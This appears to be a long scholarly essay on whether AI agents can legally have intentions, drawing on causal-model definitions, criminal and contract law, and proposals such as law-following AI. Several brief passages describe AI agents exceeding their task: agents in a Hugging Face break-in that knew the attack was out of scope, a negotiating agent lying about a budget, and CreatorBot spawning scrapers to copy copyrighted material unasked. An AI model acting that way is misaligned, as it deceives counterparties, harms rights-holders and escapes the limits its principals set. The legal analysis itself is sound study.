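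They conclude that a system with such beliefs, desires and intentions can have sufficient mens rea to commit a crime. Their example is the Random Darknet Shopper, a program that bought objects at random from illegal online markets for an art exhibition in Switzerland. When it bought some Ecstasy tablets, the local prosecutor considered charges but dropped them once satisfied that nobody would sell or take the drugs. The case illustrates criminal conduct better than mens rea, because a program that buys at random is hardly aiming to buy drugs.

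The argument is also somewhat circular. Ashton notes that Bratman's work and the AI research of the 1980s may have influenced each other, so it is not surprising that the software fits the theory. A programmer can also call a component "intention" without making it function as one. Agents built on language models usually have no such component, so a general test has to be based on how a system's choices depend on their results.

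### Would the agent have acted anyway?

Several computer scientists have converged on a test under which an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. In that case, the outcome was part of its reason for acting. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow. If the plants were certain to grow whatever she did, she would no longer want to water them.

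To apply the test to the scheduling agent, suppose its choices fit these values, which economists call utilities: 10 for a free slot, −1 for cancelling a booking, and 0 for the stranger's distress. The agent picks the action with the higher total.

| Situation | Cancel the booking | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 9 | 0 |
| The slot is free anyway | 9 | 10 |
| The stranger is distressed anyway | 9 | 0 |
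| The stranger stays calm anyway | 9 | 0 |

The agent cancels, but if the slot were going to be free anyway, it would do better to leave the calendar alone, so it intended to free the slot. It would cancel whether or not the stranger was going to be distressed, so it at most foresaw the distress.

The result would be the same if the agent slightly disliked upsetting people. With distress at minus 3, cancelling would yield 6, which is still better than doing nothing, so the agent would cancel despite the distress. It would leave the booking alone only if distress were worse than minus 9.

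The simple test fails when an agent has two reasons for one action. Suppose a spiteful agent values the stranger's distress at 5, so that cancelling yields 14. Doing nothing would yield 10 if the slot were free anyway and 5 if the distress were guaranteed. The agent would still cancel in either case, so it would seem to intend neither result. But if both results were guaranteed, doing nothing would yield 15, and the agent would not cancel. A satisfactory definition therefore has to consider outcomes in groups.

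### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention using causal models. A causal model is a list of variables, such as whether a slot is free, with equations that state how each depends on the others. The agent assigns a probability to each situation it considers possible and a utility to each possible outcome. Its expected utility from an action is the average of those utilities, weighted by the probabilities.

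Under their definition, an agent intends an action if it had an alternative, did the action, and expected at least as much utility from it as from anything else it could have done. A person having an epileptic seizure has no alternative, so the seizure is not an intended action.

The second stage concerns the variables that the agent was trying to affect. It intends to affect a set of variables O by doing *a* if there is a set O′, containing O, for which two conditions hold:

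1. Expected utility of *a* ≤ expected utility of the best alternative *a*′, with every variable in O′ fixed at the value that *a* would have given it.
2. No smaller set drawn from O′ satisfies the first condition.

For the spiteful agent, O′ has to contain both the free slot and the distress, so the agent intends to affect both. For the ordinary agent, the pair also satisfies the first condition, since doing nothing would yield 10 against 9. But the free slot alone satisfies it, so the second condition removes the distress. The comparison has to cover every smaller set, including those that omit the outcome being tested. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, restates the condition to cover only sets that include that outcome. On that wording, the ordinary agent would also intend the distress.

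The final stage identifies which result the agent intended. A surgeon removes part of a cancer patient's lung, and the patient dies. The surgeon meant to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore also require that the agent consider the result possible and that no other possible value of the variable have a higher expected utility.

Whether an outcome counts as intended can depend on which alternatives the analyst compares. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a philanthropist can fund five schools and four clinics, or two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1, and either programme costs 1 to run. He chooses the first, which yields 8. If the five schools were guaranteed, he would switch to the second programme, which would then yield 9, so he seems to have intended only the schools. If the first programme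 is instead compared with doing nothing, he intended both the schools and the clinics. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the second answer and suggest using a natural default for comparison, but a court might have to hear argument about what the default was.

Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on how finely the model divides events. In a well-known puzzle, a bystander saves five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it onto a loop of track, where hitting one man stops it. The bystander intended the man's death if the model treats the impact and the death as a single event, but only the impact if it treats them as separate. A lawyer for the scheduling agent's owner could similarly argue that the agent intended an empty slot but not the stranger's loss of it. In tort, the substantial certainty test largely avoids this dispute.

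### Outcomes that the agent does not control

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition requires an intended result to be the best possible one, which causes problems. They admit that someone who buys a lottery ticket "hopes" to win the top prize more than he intends to, and might be happy with a smaller one. Ward and colleagues give a stronger counterexample, in which a recommendation algorithm gains utility when a user keeps watching, and gains most when the user happens to fall asleep with the app running. The algorithm cannot make anyone fall asleep, yet under the definition it intends the viewing that happens while the user sleeps, but not the viewing that its recommendations produce.

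Ward and colleagues repair this with causal influence models, which are diagrams of an agent's decisions, the events they affect and the utilities that result. They call a rule for choosing actions a policy. A setting is one complete way that the background facts could be. An agent that follows a policy intentionally causes an outcome in a given setting if:

1. The outcome belongs to some group of outcomes, each paired with a set of settings, and the given setting is among those paired with this outcome.
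2. An alternative policy would have at least as high an expected utility if those outcomes were guaranteed in those settings.
3. No smaller choice of outcomes or settings would be enough.

On any morning when the stranger has already cancelled before the agent sends its command, the agent does not intentionally free the slot, because the slot would have been free whatever the agent did. Ward and colleagues prove that whenever an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. They also prove that the outcome must lie on a path from the decision to something the agent values. If the agent gives no weight to distress or to anything distress leads to, it cannot intend the distress.

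Applying this definition requires knowledge of the agent's beliefs and utilities, which observers usually lack. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which an experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses the best policy under every possible change to its surroundings and departs from an alternative policy only when doing so is strictly better. No existing agent is that reliable. A change in behaviour is therefore only evidence of intention, and that evidence is weaker if the experimenter accidentally changed anything else.

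### Definitions drawn from criminal law

All of these definitions count side effects as unintended, including the deaths when a man bombs a plane for the insurance. In Ashton's version, the payout is worth 100 to him, a shopping trip is worth 1, and the deaths count for some negative amount. If the payout were guaranteed whatever he did, he would go shopping. If only the deaths were guaranteed, he would still plant the bomb, because he would be 99 better off than by shopping. He therefore did not directly intend to kill anyone, but most courts would find him guilty of murder.

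Ashton's own definitions start from legal sources, mostly English and American. They cover four kinds of intent.

| Kind | An agent intends a result through an action if | Scheduling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | It had a choice; it can observe or infer the result; by its own estimate the action can cause the result; and either it aims at the result or it had an option less likely to cause it. | Getting the user an appointment |
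| Means-end | It directly intends some further result through a plan that includes the action; the action causes the nearer result; and the further result cannot happen without the nearer one. | Freeing the slot |
| Oblique | It intends some other result through the action, and it is almost certain, by its own estimate, that either the action alone or the action together with that other result will cause this one. | Upsetting the stranger, if the agent is almost sure of it |
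| Ulterior | It can foresee a later situation in which it would intend the result through the action, and it is already committed to acting if that situation arises. | Being set to cancel a booking whenever the day is full |

The definition of direct intent is too broad. An agent meets its last condition merely by having had a safer option. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend can foresee a crash and could have stayed in lane, so under this definition he would directly intend the crash, although the law calls him reckless. The scheduling agent would likewise directly intend the stranger's distress. Ashton argues that the condition reflects what courts do when they cannot observe a defendant's thoughts, and gives the example of someone who aims a loaded gun at another person and fires. Having had a safer option is often good evidence that an agent aimed at the outcome, but it should not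 be enough to establish that.

The means-end definition matches the law better. In an English case from 1960, a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, because the bribe was a necessary part of his plan.

For oblique intent, Ashton supplies a formula. The agent obliquely intends a side effect *x* of an action *a*, taken to achieve a result *y*, if either of these holds for a high threshold C:

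- The probability of *x*, given *a*, is greater than C.
- The probability of *x*, given *a* and *y*, is greater than C.

The second condition covers unreliable methods. If a bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, planting it will probably kill nobody. But if it does explode and the bomber gets what he wants, the crew will almost certainly die, so he obliquely intends their deaths. A scheduling agent whose cancellations succeed one time in ten would likewise obliquely intend to upset people if nearly everyone it removed was upset. The formula does not include utilities, so a court could apply it without working out what the agent valued. But the court would need the agent's own probability estimates, and some agents never make any.

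Once a developer finishes training an agent and fixes its policy, the agent may be committed to acting in a certain way in situations that have not arisen yet. Ashton points out that, because of ulterior intent, such an agent might already be committing a crime on the day of its release, and compares this to the "pre-crime" of *Minority Report*. English law on attempts offers some protection against this by requiring an act that is more than merely preparatory.

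### Agents that do not plan

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Some systems learn or receive a model of the world and use it to predict the results of their actions. Model-free systems learn only a policy that links each situation to an action, so they act without predicting the results.

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that these systems can still have intentions. They compare the systems to people acting quickly and from habit. A driver changes gear without deliberating, but few would say the gear change was unintentional. Ashton and Franklin then apply a test from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, under which a person intends a result if she wants it, believes her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The reward serves as something like a want.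 Training makes the system more likely to repeat actions that led to reward, and Ashton and Franklin suggest that this can stand in for the belief and for acting on it.

They then concede: "Perhaps we are stretching belief too far." A belief that deleting bookings frees slots would normally help an agent in new situations. A model-free scheduler trained only on full calendars might keep deleting bookings when the slot was already free, and would then fail the guarantee test. A commuter who turns towards the office on a Saturday out of habit can notice her mistake and turn round, because she also has a belief about where the road leads.

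Ashton and Franklin suggest an alternative based on failure. Duff also proposed that people intend the effects without which they would regard their action as a failure. Many reinforcement learning systems estimate how much reward to expect from each situation, so an outcome that falls short of the estimate could count as a kind of disappointment. This approach does not require a belief about how the action works. But an observer would need a causal model to find out which missing result caused the shortfall in reward.

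They end by suggesting that a model-free system may have intentions only when considered together with the environment that trained it. This fits poorly with Ashton's earlier requirement that an agent have the intention when it acts, because training is over by then. The argument is more persuasive for systems that are model-free only in name. "Model-free" refers to a training method, and a large neural network trained this way may still learn to represent the consequences of its actions. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular network does so.

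### Thermostats and other simple systems

A common objection is that almost anything would count as having intentions under these tests. A thermostat leaves the boiler off if someone keeps the room warm by other means, so it passes the behavioural test for intending to warm the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition covers "a very broad range of systems".

The test draws some useful distinctions among simple machines. A target-seeking torpedo would chase a ship even if another torpedo were certain to sink the ship. It therefore does not intend to sink the ship, and at most it intends to close the distance.

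Dennett considered an even simpler case, the lectern in his lecture room. If we say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move. But everyone knew that already, so the description adds no predictive power. Dennett was willing to attribute a few belief-like states to the thermostat, though hardly beliefs about heat, since the same device could control the water level in a tank. He then imagined giving it an eye that can spot people shivering, the information that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to shop around for fuel. The more it can perceive and do, the fewer other jobs it could perform without changes to its internal organisation, and the more natural it becomes to say that it has beliefs about this particular room.

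Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter requirement, that we should explain a pattern of behaviour by wants only when no single mechanism accounts for it. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many cues, and no single chemical mechanism explains all of that behaviour and nothing else. The behaviour forms a pattern because the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. One simple mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so there is no need to mention wants. An agent that can get a slot by cancelling a booking, asking the clinic for an extra one or persuading someone to swap is much more like the animal.

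These replies show that the functional view does not attribute intentions to every device. But they treat intention as a matter of degree, while a court needs a yes-or-no answer. Legislators could choose a threshold, as they do for the age of criminal responsibility, but the functional role of intentions does not determine where it should be.

### Aim without blame

Critics can also say that the definitions capture only what a system is aiming at, when courts need to decide whether it deserves blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner agree that these are different questions and define blameworthiness separately. An agent's degree of blameworthiness for an outcome depends on how much more likely its action made that outcome than an alternative would have. The degree is lower if the alternative would have been more burdensome for the agent. If cancelling raises the chance of distress from 0 to 95%,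 and doing nothing would have been no more burdensome, the scheduling agent's degree of blameworthiness for the distress is 0.95, even though it did not intend it.

An agent can also intend an outcome and have a degree of blameworthiness of zero. Suppose that Jones poisons Smith, but that Black would certainly have made Jones shoot Smith otherwise. Jones intended to kill Smith, but if he was certain of Black's plan, his degree of blameworthiness is zero, because nothing he could have done would have made the death less likely. Most people would still blame him. The number seems to measure how much difference an agent could have made, not whether it deserves condemnation, and an analyst could calculate it for a machine that nobody would think of blaming.

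Ashton's definitions have a similar gap. Some philosophers hold that people are morally responsible only if they know the moral significance of what they do. Ashton leaves this requirement out for AI systems, relying on the rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse. That rule assumes that the defendant could have learned the law and had some reason to obey it.

A defender of the functional view can accept all this and reply that a machine, like a small child, may intend a harm without being answerable for it. The machine's intention might even matter more for other people's guilt than for its own. Ashton suggests that owners would find it harder to claim they did not know what their systems were trying to do if they had a workable definition of intention to check them against.

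## The case that the law may ascribe intention whatever the machine is like

Defenders of the third position think courts can leave open whether a machine really has intentions. They see ascribing an intention as a legal decision that affects who pays, who has to keep a bargain and who goes to prison, and they think judges should make it with those effects in mind. A judge could then treat the scheduling agent's cancellation as intentional without taking sides between Véliz and Dennett. Courts have long ascribed states of mind for practical reasons, but nearly always to people or to organisations made up of people.

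### What intent is for

Gervais and Nay give the fullest statement of this position in *The Phantom Agent* (2026). They reject the view that, because machines lack minds, the intention must always have been some human's, and they also reject making capable machines legal persons. Legal intent, they argue, is a tool for allocating responsibility, and it serves different purposes in different areas of law. In contract, it separates binding promises from jokes and social arrangements. In criminal law, it separates deliberate wrongdoing from accidents and affects the sentence. In tort, a finding of intent can make the defendant liable for more of the harm, remove some defences and justify punitive damages. On this account, Searle's distinction between original and derived intentionality hardly matters, because courts have never required that an intention be original.

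Gervais and Nay also cite *Morissette v. United States* (1952), in which the Supreme Court required proof of criminal intent but expected jurors to infer it from the circumstances. Some doctrines go further than inference. If a man shoots at one person and hits another, courts treat him as having intended to hit the victim. If someone deliberately avoids learning a fact, courts may treat them as knowing it.

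These examples support the argument less than Gervais and Nay suggest. A juror who infers an intention is trying to establish a fact about the defendant and can be wrong. Morissette had taken spent bomb casings from an Air Force range, and he won because he might really have believed the Air Force had abandoned them. The shooter and the person who avoids the facts are better examples of ascription, but each has a guilty state of mind very close to the one the court ascribes.

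### Status, attribution and governance

Gervais and Nay separate three questions that they think people confuse. Status concerns whether something is a legal person with rights and duties. Attribution concerns to whom a court should assign conduct and intentions. Governance concerns the liability rules, regulation and insurance that manage risks and compensate victims. An AI system can lack legal status while its behaviour still has legal effects. For example, if a company's AI agent lies about the company's budget in a negotiation, a court could treat the lie as the company's own misrepresentation, even though no employee thought of it. Employers already bear the risk of how staff use their discretion.

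Gervais and Nay argue that the law can treat a machine's conduct as intentional without in effect making the machine a legal person. Attribution can work one area of law at a time, so that conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law. It also gives the machine no right to sue or own property, and the liability falls on the people or company behind it. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court treated an algorithm's choice of videos as TikTok's own expression, without giving the algorithm legal standing, so the company could not rely on its immunity for other people's content.

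They propose five factors for deciding when to treat a system's conduct as intentional:

- **Autonomy.** The system starts actions or chooses methods that nobody specified.
- **Persistence.** It adapts to obstacles and keeps pursuing the same objective, as agents did in Gervais and Nay's own experiments.
- **Reliance.** Its design leads people to trust it or become attached to it.
- **Opacity.** Even its designers cannot reconstruct why it acted as it did.
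- **Context.** It works in a high-risk field such as healthcare, or with children or other vulnerable people.

Of the five factors, only autonomy and persistence are evidence that a system has an aim, much as they would be on Bratman's theory. A scheduling agent that cancels a child's hospital appointment is no more aiming at the cancellation than one that cancels a haircut. Opacity may be a good reason to put the burden of proof on the company, which would then have to explain its system or lose the case, but it is not evidence of an aim.

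Gervais and Nay accept that their factors do not establish what is going on inside the machine, but they do not say how much weight each factor has. A court could often reach the same result by requiring more care towards children. Calling the conduct intentional matters mainly where a legal rule requires intent, as with fraud.

### Using the machine as evidence about people

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a more cautious fiction. They think AI systems cannot have mens rea, and they treat a system's features as evidence of fault by the people who built, deployed or used it. They call the fiction "permeable" because a court looks through the machine to those people, whereas corporate personhood often shields the people behind a company.

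They look at three kinds of feature:

- **Goals, as evidence of intention.** If a developer writes a reward function that favours getting round copyright protection, this is strong evidence that the developer intended infringement. An instruction to maximise engagement at all costs points to recklessness or negligence if the resulting content is harmful.
- **Predictions, as evidence of foresight.** A developer cannot easily call a harm unforeseeable if the system's own logs contain a warning about it.
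- **Safety design, as evidence of care.** Mukherjee and Chang use Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which leaving out a precaution is careless if B < P × L. B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose asking for confirmation would cost a clinic $1 per booking. Without that step, one booking in twenty displaces another patient, at an average loss of $100. The expected loss is 0.05 × $100 = $5 per booking, so the clinic should have included the step.

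Mukherjee and Chang's main example is an invented system called CreatorBot. A user asks it for a report on market trends, and it launches several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for any copying, and nobody can sue the bots. Mukherjee and Chang would draw a graph of how the people, companies and AI systems involved influenced each other, then examine the goals, logs and safeguards at each point to divide the blame.

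This method works well when the feature reflects a human choice, as a reward function usually does, but less well when the system came up with the plan to launch scrapers and nobody expected it to. Mukherjee and Chang describe a system's goal-directedness as the "operational will of its human creators", which is too strong for goals that emerge during training. Their treatment of foresight has a similar problem, because they would sometimes treat a developer as knowing the risks described in the training data, and a large language model's training data describes almost every risk anyone has written about. They leave the courts to set limits.

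### Contracts that no human reviewed

Contract law provides the easiest precedents for ascribing intention. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, the court ascribed an intention to a seller who said he was joking. But he had written and signed the document himself, whereas when software sends out an offer, a court first has to decide whose offer it is.

American statutes ascribe intention to the person who deployed the software and none to the software itself. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, and the federal E-SIGN Act both recognise contracts made by "electronic agents" without human review. Gervais and Nay explain that the decision to deploy the system supplies the necessary intention, provided the system acts within its authorised scope. Despite the name, these programs are not agents in the legal sense, because agency requires two legal persons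 who consent to it, as Mukherjee and Chang point out.

*Quoine v. B2C2* was harder because the outcome depended on what one party knew. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. On 19 April 2017, a fault in its systems led its software to close some customers' positions and buy the currency ether for them at the best price available. With few other sellers left, the software bought from B2C2's trading program, which was offering ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were not binding because B2C2 knew, or should have known, that the buyers were making a mistake. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

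The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) held that the knowledge that mattered was that of the programmer, Mr Boonen, from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were made. The judges asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept such an offer, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. They found that he had not. According to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), a majority of four judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have realised.

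The case gives little support to ascribing knowledge to machines. The majority looked for a real state of mind in a real person and refused to imagine what the traders would have known if they had met face to face, calling that exercise "wholly artificial". They could rely on the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, because his program was deterministic. The same input always produced the same output, so in that sense he had settled its responses in advance. An agent built on a language model may agree to terms that no programmer ever considered, and *Quoine* does not decide whose state of mind would count then. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* takes up that question.

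### What a company can know

A better precedent for ascribing a state of mind that no individual had is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several smaller cheques at once. The bank did not report these withdrawals, though the law required banks to report cash withdrawals of that size. Its lawyers argued that it lacked the knowledge the offence required, because each employee might have known only part of what mattered. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction and approved an instruction telling jurors to add together what the employees knew. It reasoned that because companies divide up information, "the aggregate of those components constitutes the corporation's knowledge" (quoted in Mukherjee and Chang).

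Without such a rule, a company could avoid conviction by making sure that no single employee knew too much. It might similarly try to avoid liability by giving a job to an AI agent that nobody supervises. But the bank's employees did know the separate facts that the court added together.

Knowledge is also easier to combine across employees than intention. If one employee knows about the withdrawals and another knows the reporting rule, the organisation has all the information it needs, but two employees with innocent aims do not together produce a guilty one. The jury in the bank's case had to find wilfulness separately, for example in the bank's flagrant indifference to its duty.

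### Machines that nobody could deceive

English criminal law once had a rule that a machine cannot be deceived. In 1903 a judge defined deceiving as inducing a man to believe something false, and lawyers assumed that a machine believes nothing. Cheating a machine could still be theft, since in 1887 a court had treated it as stealing to use a metal disc to get cigarettes from a vending machine. But someone who got a service by giving false card details to a fully automated system had neither taken any property nor deceived anyone, and this gap in the law grew as businesses automated.

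Parliament dealt with the problem in two ways. Under the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981, getting a machine to respond to a false document as if it were genuine counts as inducing a person to accept it. The Fraud Act 2006 made it a crime to dishonestly make a false representation for gain or to cause loss, whether or not anyone believes it. The Act also covers representations submitted to a device that responds without human intervention.

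The 1981 Act is a clear example of ascription because it treats a machine's response like a person's acceptance without implying that the machine believes anything. The 2006 Act avoids the need for ascription by removing the victim's state of mind from the offence. Parliament had to make both changes. Judges were unwilling to say that a machine had a belief just because it would be convenient. Doing so would also have widened a crime after the defendant had acted. The machines were also in the victim's position, so nobody was proposing to blame them.

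### Punishing AI systems

Gabriel Hallevy went further in 2010, arguing that an AI system that meets all the elements of an offence should be criminally liable for it, as a company would be. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, make a more careful case for convicting machines, but decide against it. They focus on "Hard AI Crimes", in which a machine does something criminal but no identifiable person is criminally at fault. In one example, a program that buys necessities for student rooms learns to shop more widely and buys Ecstasy, which its developers could not reasonably have foreseen.

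Abbott and Sarch see two possible benefits of punishing an AI system. Destroying or disabling a program would cost its owners and developers money, so they would take more care. A conviction might also show victims that the state takes the wrong against them seriously. But Abbott and Sarch warn that a public demand for revenge does not make the revenge just. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, argue that researchers still don't know how best to satisfy the victims of AI harm, and that the public may be disappointed whether or not courts punish AI systems.

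The obvious objection is that a machine has no guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch consider three answers:

- **Borrow a state of mind.** Courts could ascribe the intention of a developer, owner or user to the machine, as they ascribe employees' intentions to companies. This doesn't help in the hard cases, where there is no guilty person to borrow from.
- **Do without one.** Legislators could create strict liability offences for AI systems. Abbott and Sarch think this would be less unjust than it is for people, because a machine without feelings or interests cannot be wronged. Legislators would also have to get round the voluntary act requirement.
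- **Define one for machines.** Courts could say that a system acted with purpose if it looked for ways to make a result more likely and adjusted its behaviour accordingly. They could say that it knew something if, for example, it would confirm the fact when asked and would change its plans on learning otherwise.

The definitions in the third answer resemble the functional view, but Abbott and Sarch claim only that the law could deem a machine to have these states. They rely on a common theory that criminal guilt consists in showing too little regard for legally protected interests, and so depends more on what conduct shows than on private feelings. They imagine a self-driving car that hits pedestrians because they cast shadows and it drives more reliably with fewer shadows. They suspect that the car would count as hitting the pedestrians intentionally, as a means to driving better.

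Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI is coherent but not justified. Punishment might suggest that machines are on a par with human beings, encourage claims for AI rights and hurt innocent owners and users, and it would require radical changes to criminal law. They prefer modest changes to the offences that apply to people, together with wider civil liability. Their account of deterrence supports this conclusion, because the threat of punishing AI would work by influencing people, whom the state can fine directly.

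### Duties without personhood

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. It calls such an agent a "legal actor", meaning that the law treats the agent's actions as its own and that the agent can violate duties. Rights and duties already do not always go together, since a small child has rights but few duties. The paper acknowledges that the historical precedent for duties without rights is slavery, and that societies may find it hard to withhold rights from AI agents indefinitely.

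Their main reason is that an AI agent can read a law, work out whether a plan would break it and change the plan. They write that we should blame the stabber and not the knife, but that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They are particularly worried about agents that work for governments. A human official may refuse an unlawful order, while an agent that is merely loyal would obey it whenever doing so served its superiors. Legal immunities often make it hard to sue officials afterwards.

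Many laws require a state of mind. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest ascribing one to AI agents by whichever method best protects life, liberty and the rule of law. A court might treat an agent as knowing any information it received during the task. The court might also consider the agent's instructions, its written reasoning and scientific evidence about its internal workings. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, which would be evidence that they knew this. However, O'Keefe and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not show how a model reached its decision. If no method works, legislators could write offences with no mental element for AI agents. For example, an agent would break a ban on false statements in business by making one, whatever it knew or intended.

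Even if nobody can penalise an agent for breaking these duties, O'Keefe and colleagues would enforce them mainly through people, who would have to design agents to follow the law and, in some high-stakes settings, show that the agents do so before deploying them. This looks much like a product safety standard. But an inspector who tests whether an agent commits fraud still needs a definition of fraud by an agent, which must either ascribe knowledge to the agent or leave knowledge out. Ascription is easier to justify here than at a trial, because the inspector is trying to prevent harm rather than condemn anyone. O'Keefe and colleagues do not settle which laws agents should follow, and they would let agents take some legal risks.

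### Companies have people in them

Supporters of ascription often point out that courts convict companies even though companies have no minds. But as Abbott and Sarch note, a company is composed of the people who act for it, whereas an AI system may have no identifiable people whose states of mind a court could use. Mukherjee and Chang add that corporate criminal liability presupposes a guilty human whose intention the court can ascribe to the company. Courts usually take a state of mind that someone really had and treat it as the company's, but if they ascribed an intention to the scheduling agent, they might be inventing one.

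Courts sometimes ascribe to a company more than anyone in it was thinking. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 1952 New Jersey decision under which a company has notice of whatever is in its own records. An agent's log could be such a record. If a clinic's agent logged that the three o'clock slot belonged to a patient, a court could treat the clinic as knowing it, even if no employee had read the log. This seems fair because the clinic's staff could have read it. It is much less clear how the rule would apply to an open-source program with no organisation behind it. If the log also contained the agent's plan to cancel the booking, the clinic could be treated as having notice of the plan, but that would not mean it had adopted the plan.

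### Blame that a fiction may not deserve

A criminal conviction condemns the defendant as well as imposing a penalty. Abbott and Sarch quote the philosopher Antony Duff's objection that strict criminal liability unjustly portrays innocent people as wrongdoers. If machines have no interests, a false portrayal does not wrong them, but it could still make the condemnation in a conviction carry less weight.

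Gervais and Nay reject criminal intent for machines because they think punishment presupposes someone who can be morally blamed. They add that AI systems can change form, so punishing them afterwards has little force. The first reason is a significant concession, because if legal intent were only a tool for allocating responsibility, it would not matter whether the machine could deserve blame. Gervais and Nay can reply that criminal courts use intent partly to express moral blame, so it works only on defendants who can be blamed. But then a criminal court has to consider what the defendant is like.

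Ascription could also be unjust to people. If a court treated an agent's theft of data as intentional and ascribed that intention to the manager who deployed the agent, the manager would be convicted of theft for being, at worst, careless. A similar fiction in contract law leaves the deployer with a bad bargain, a risk people accept when they let software trade for them. The objection is weaker if the defendant is a company, because courts already convict companies based on their employees' intentions and a company cannot go to prison.

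Gervais and Nay avoid this injustice by judging people on their own choices. A deployer who knows that a system may behave dangerously and releases it without adequate safeguards could be reckless. One who deliberately avoids testing it could be wilfully blind to the danger. They also suggest new offences for creating unjustifiable risks, which would apply even if no harm followed. In criminal law, this brings them close to the fourth position. Its best-known defenders, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, deny that AI systems have intentions but would sometimes let courts presume them.

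## The case for judging only the people behind the machine

A company that puts an AI agent to work chooses the agent, decides what it can do and profits from it. The fourth position is that courts should judge those choices, not whether the agent intended anything. This position does not depend on proving that machines lack intentions. A dog may well mean to bite a postman, but the postman still sues the owner. However, many legal rules require intention, and the people behind a machine often had none.

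### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) say they think current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. Liability in areas such as free speech, copyright and crime often depends on what someone intended, so a company might escape it by giving a job to a program. They respond that the program was never the responsible party. They describe technology as a relationship between people who use a machine and people affected by it. They call the people who design, deploy and use the machine the "real parties in interest", a legal term for those who really have something at stake in a case.

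An AI program then resembles an agent in the legal sense, meaning someone who acts on behalf of another person, called the principal. The difference is that the program has no intentions and creates risks. Ayres and Balkin think people can be liable for such a program in three ways:

- for what it does on their behalf, as an employer is liable for an employee;
- for designing, training or supervising it carelessly;
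- for hosting it for others to use, if a reasonable person would know that it might cause harm.

They add that, in general, nobody should get a lighter duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one.

To deal with rules that require intention, they borrow two techniques from existing law. The first is to presume that an AI program intends the "reasonable and foreseeable consequences" of its actions. The second is to hold people to an objective standard. Where a rule requires a human defendant to have acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain and deploy a program would instead have to take reasonable care. Where people are already held to a higher standard, as with strict liability or the special care that a trustee owes, the same standard would apply when a program does the work.

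The first technique fits badly with the essay's title. A court that presumes an intention still ascribes one to the machine, as Gervais and Nay would, even if the only purpose is to make a person or company pay. It may also ascribe intention too readily. Ayres and Balkin rely on tort law's substantial certainty test, but a foreseeable result may be far from certain. When the scheduling agent overwrites a booking because it did not check the calendar, the stranger's loss is foreseeable, so a court would have to presume that the agent intended it and treat an accident as an intentional wrong. The second technique avoids this problem because it concerns only what people should have done.

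### Liberty and subjective tests

Ayres and Balkin also argue that machines aren't entitled to the protection that subjective tests give people. Their main example is American libel law. A politician who sues over a false statement must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Many people harmed by false statements therefore get nothing. Courts accept this because speakers who could lose a lawsuit over an honest mistake might not speak at all.

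The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, when it required prosecutors to prove that the defendant had some understanding that his messages were threatening. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people may censor themselves because they are unsure where the legal line is, fear that a court will make a mistake, or worry about legal costs.

A program does not fear lawsuits and has no liberty to lose. Ayres and Balkin conclude that there is therefore no reason to examine a speaker's state of mind when the speaker is software, and that nothing then outweighs the harm to victims.

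But readers also have a right to receive information. Ayres and Balkin answer that courts apply the same standard whether they start from the speaker's rights or the reader's, and do not excuse a malicious libel because somebody might want to read it. But the actual malice rule matters most for honest mistakes, and readers lose information when a newspaper stays silent for fear of making one. Liability can also deter the people who develop AI models. A company that must pay for careless errors about senators may train its model to refuse questions about senators. Ayres and Balkin accept that the law should not chill "useful innovations", but they do not explain how much false speech it should tolerate to protect them.

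### An invented criminal record

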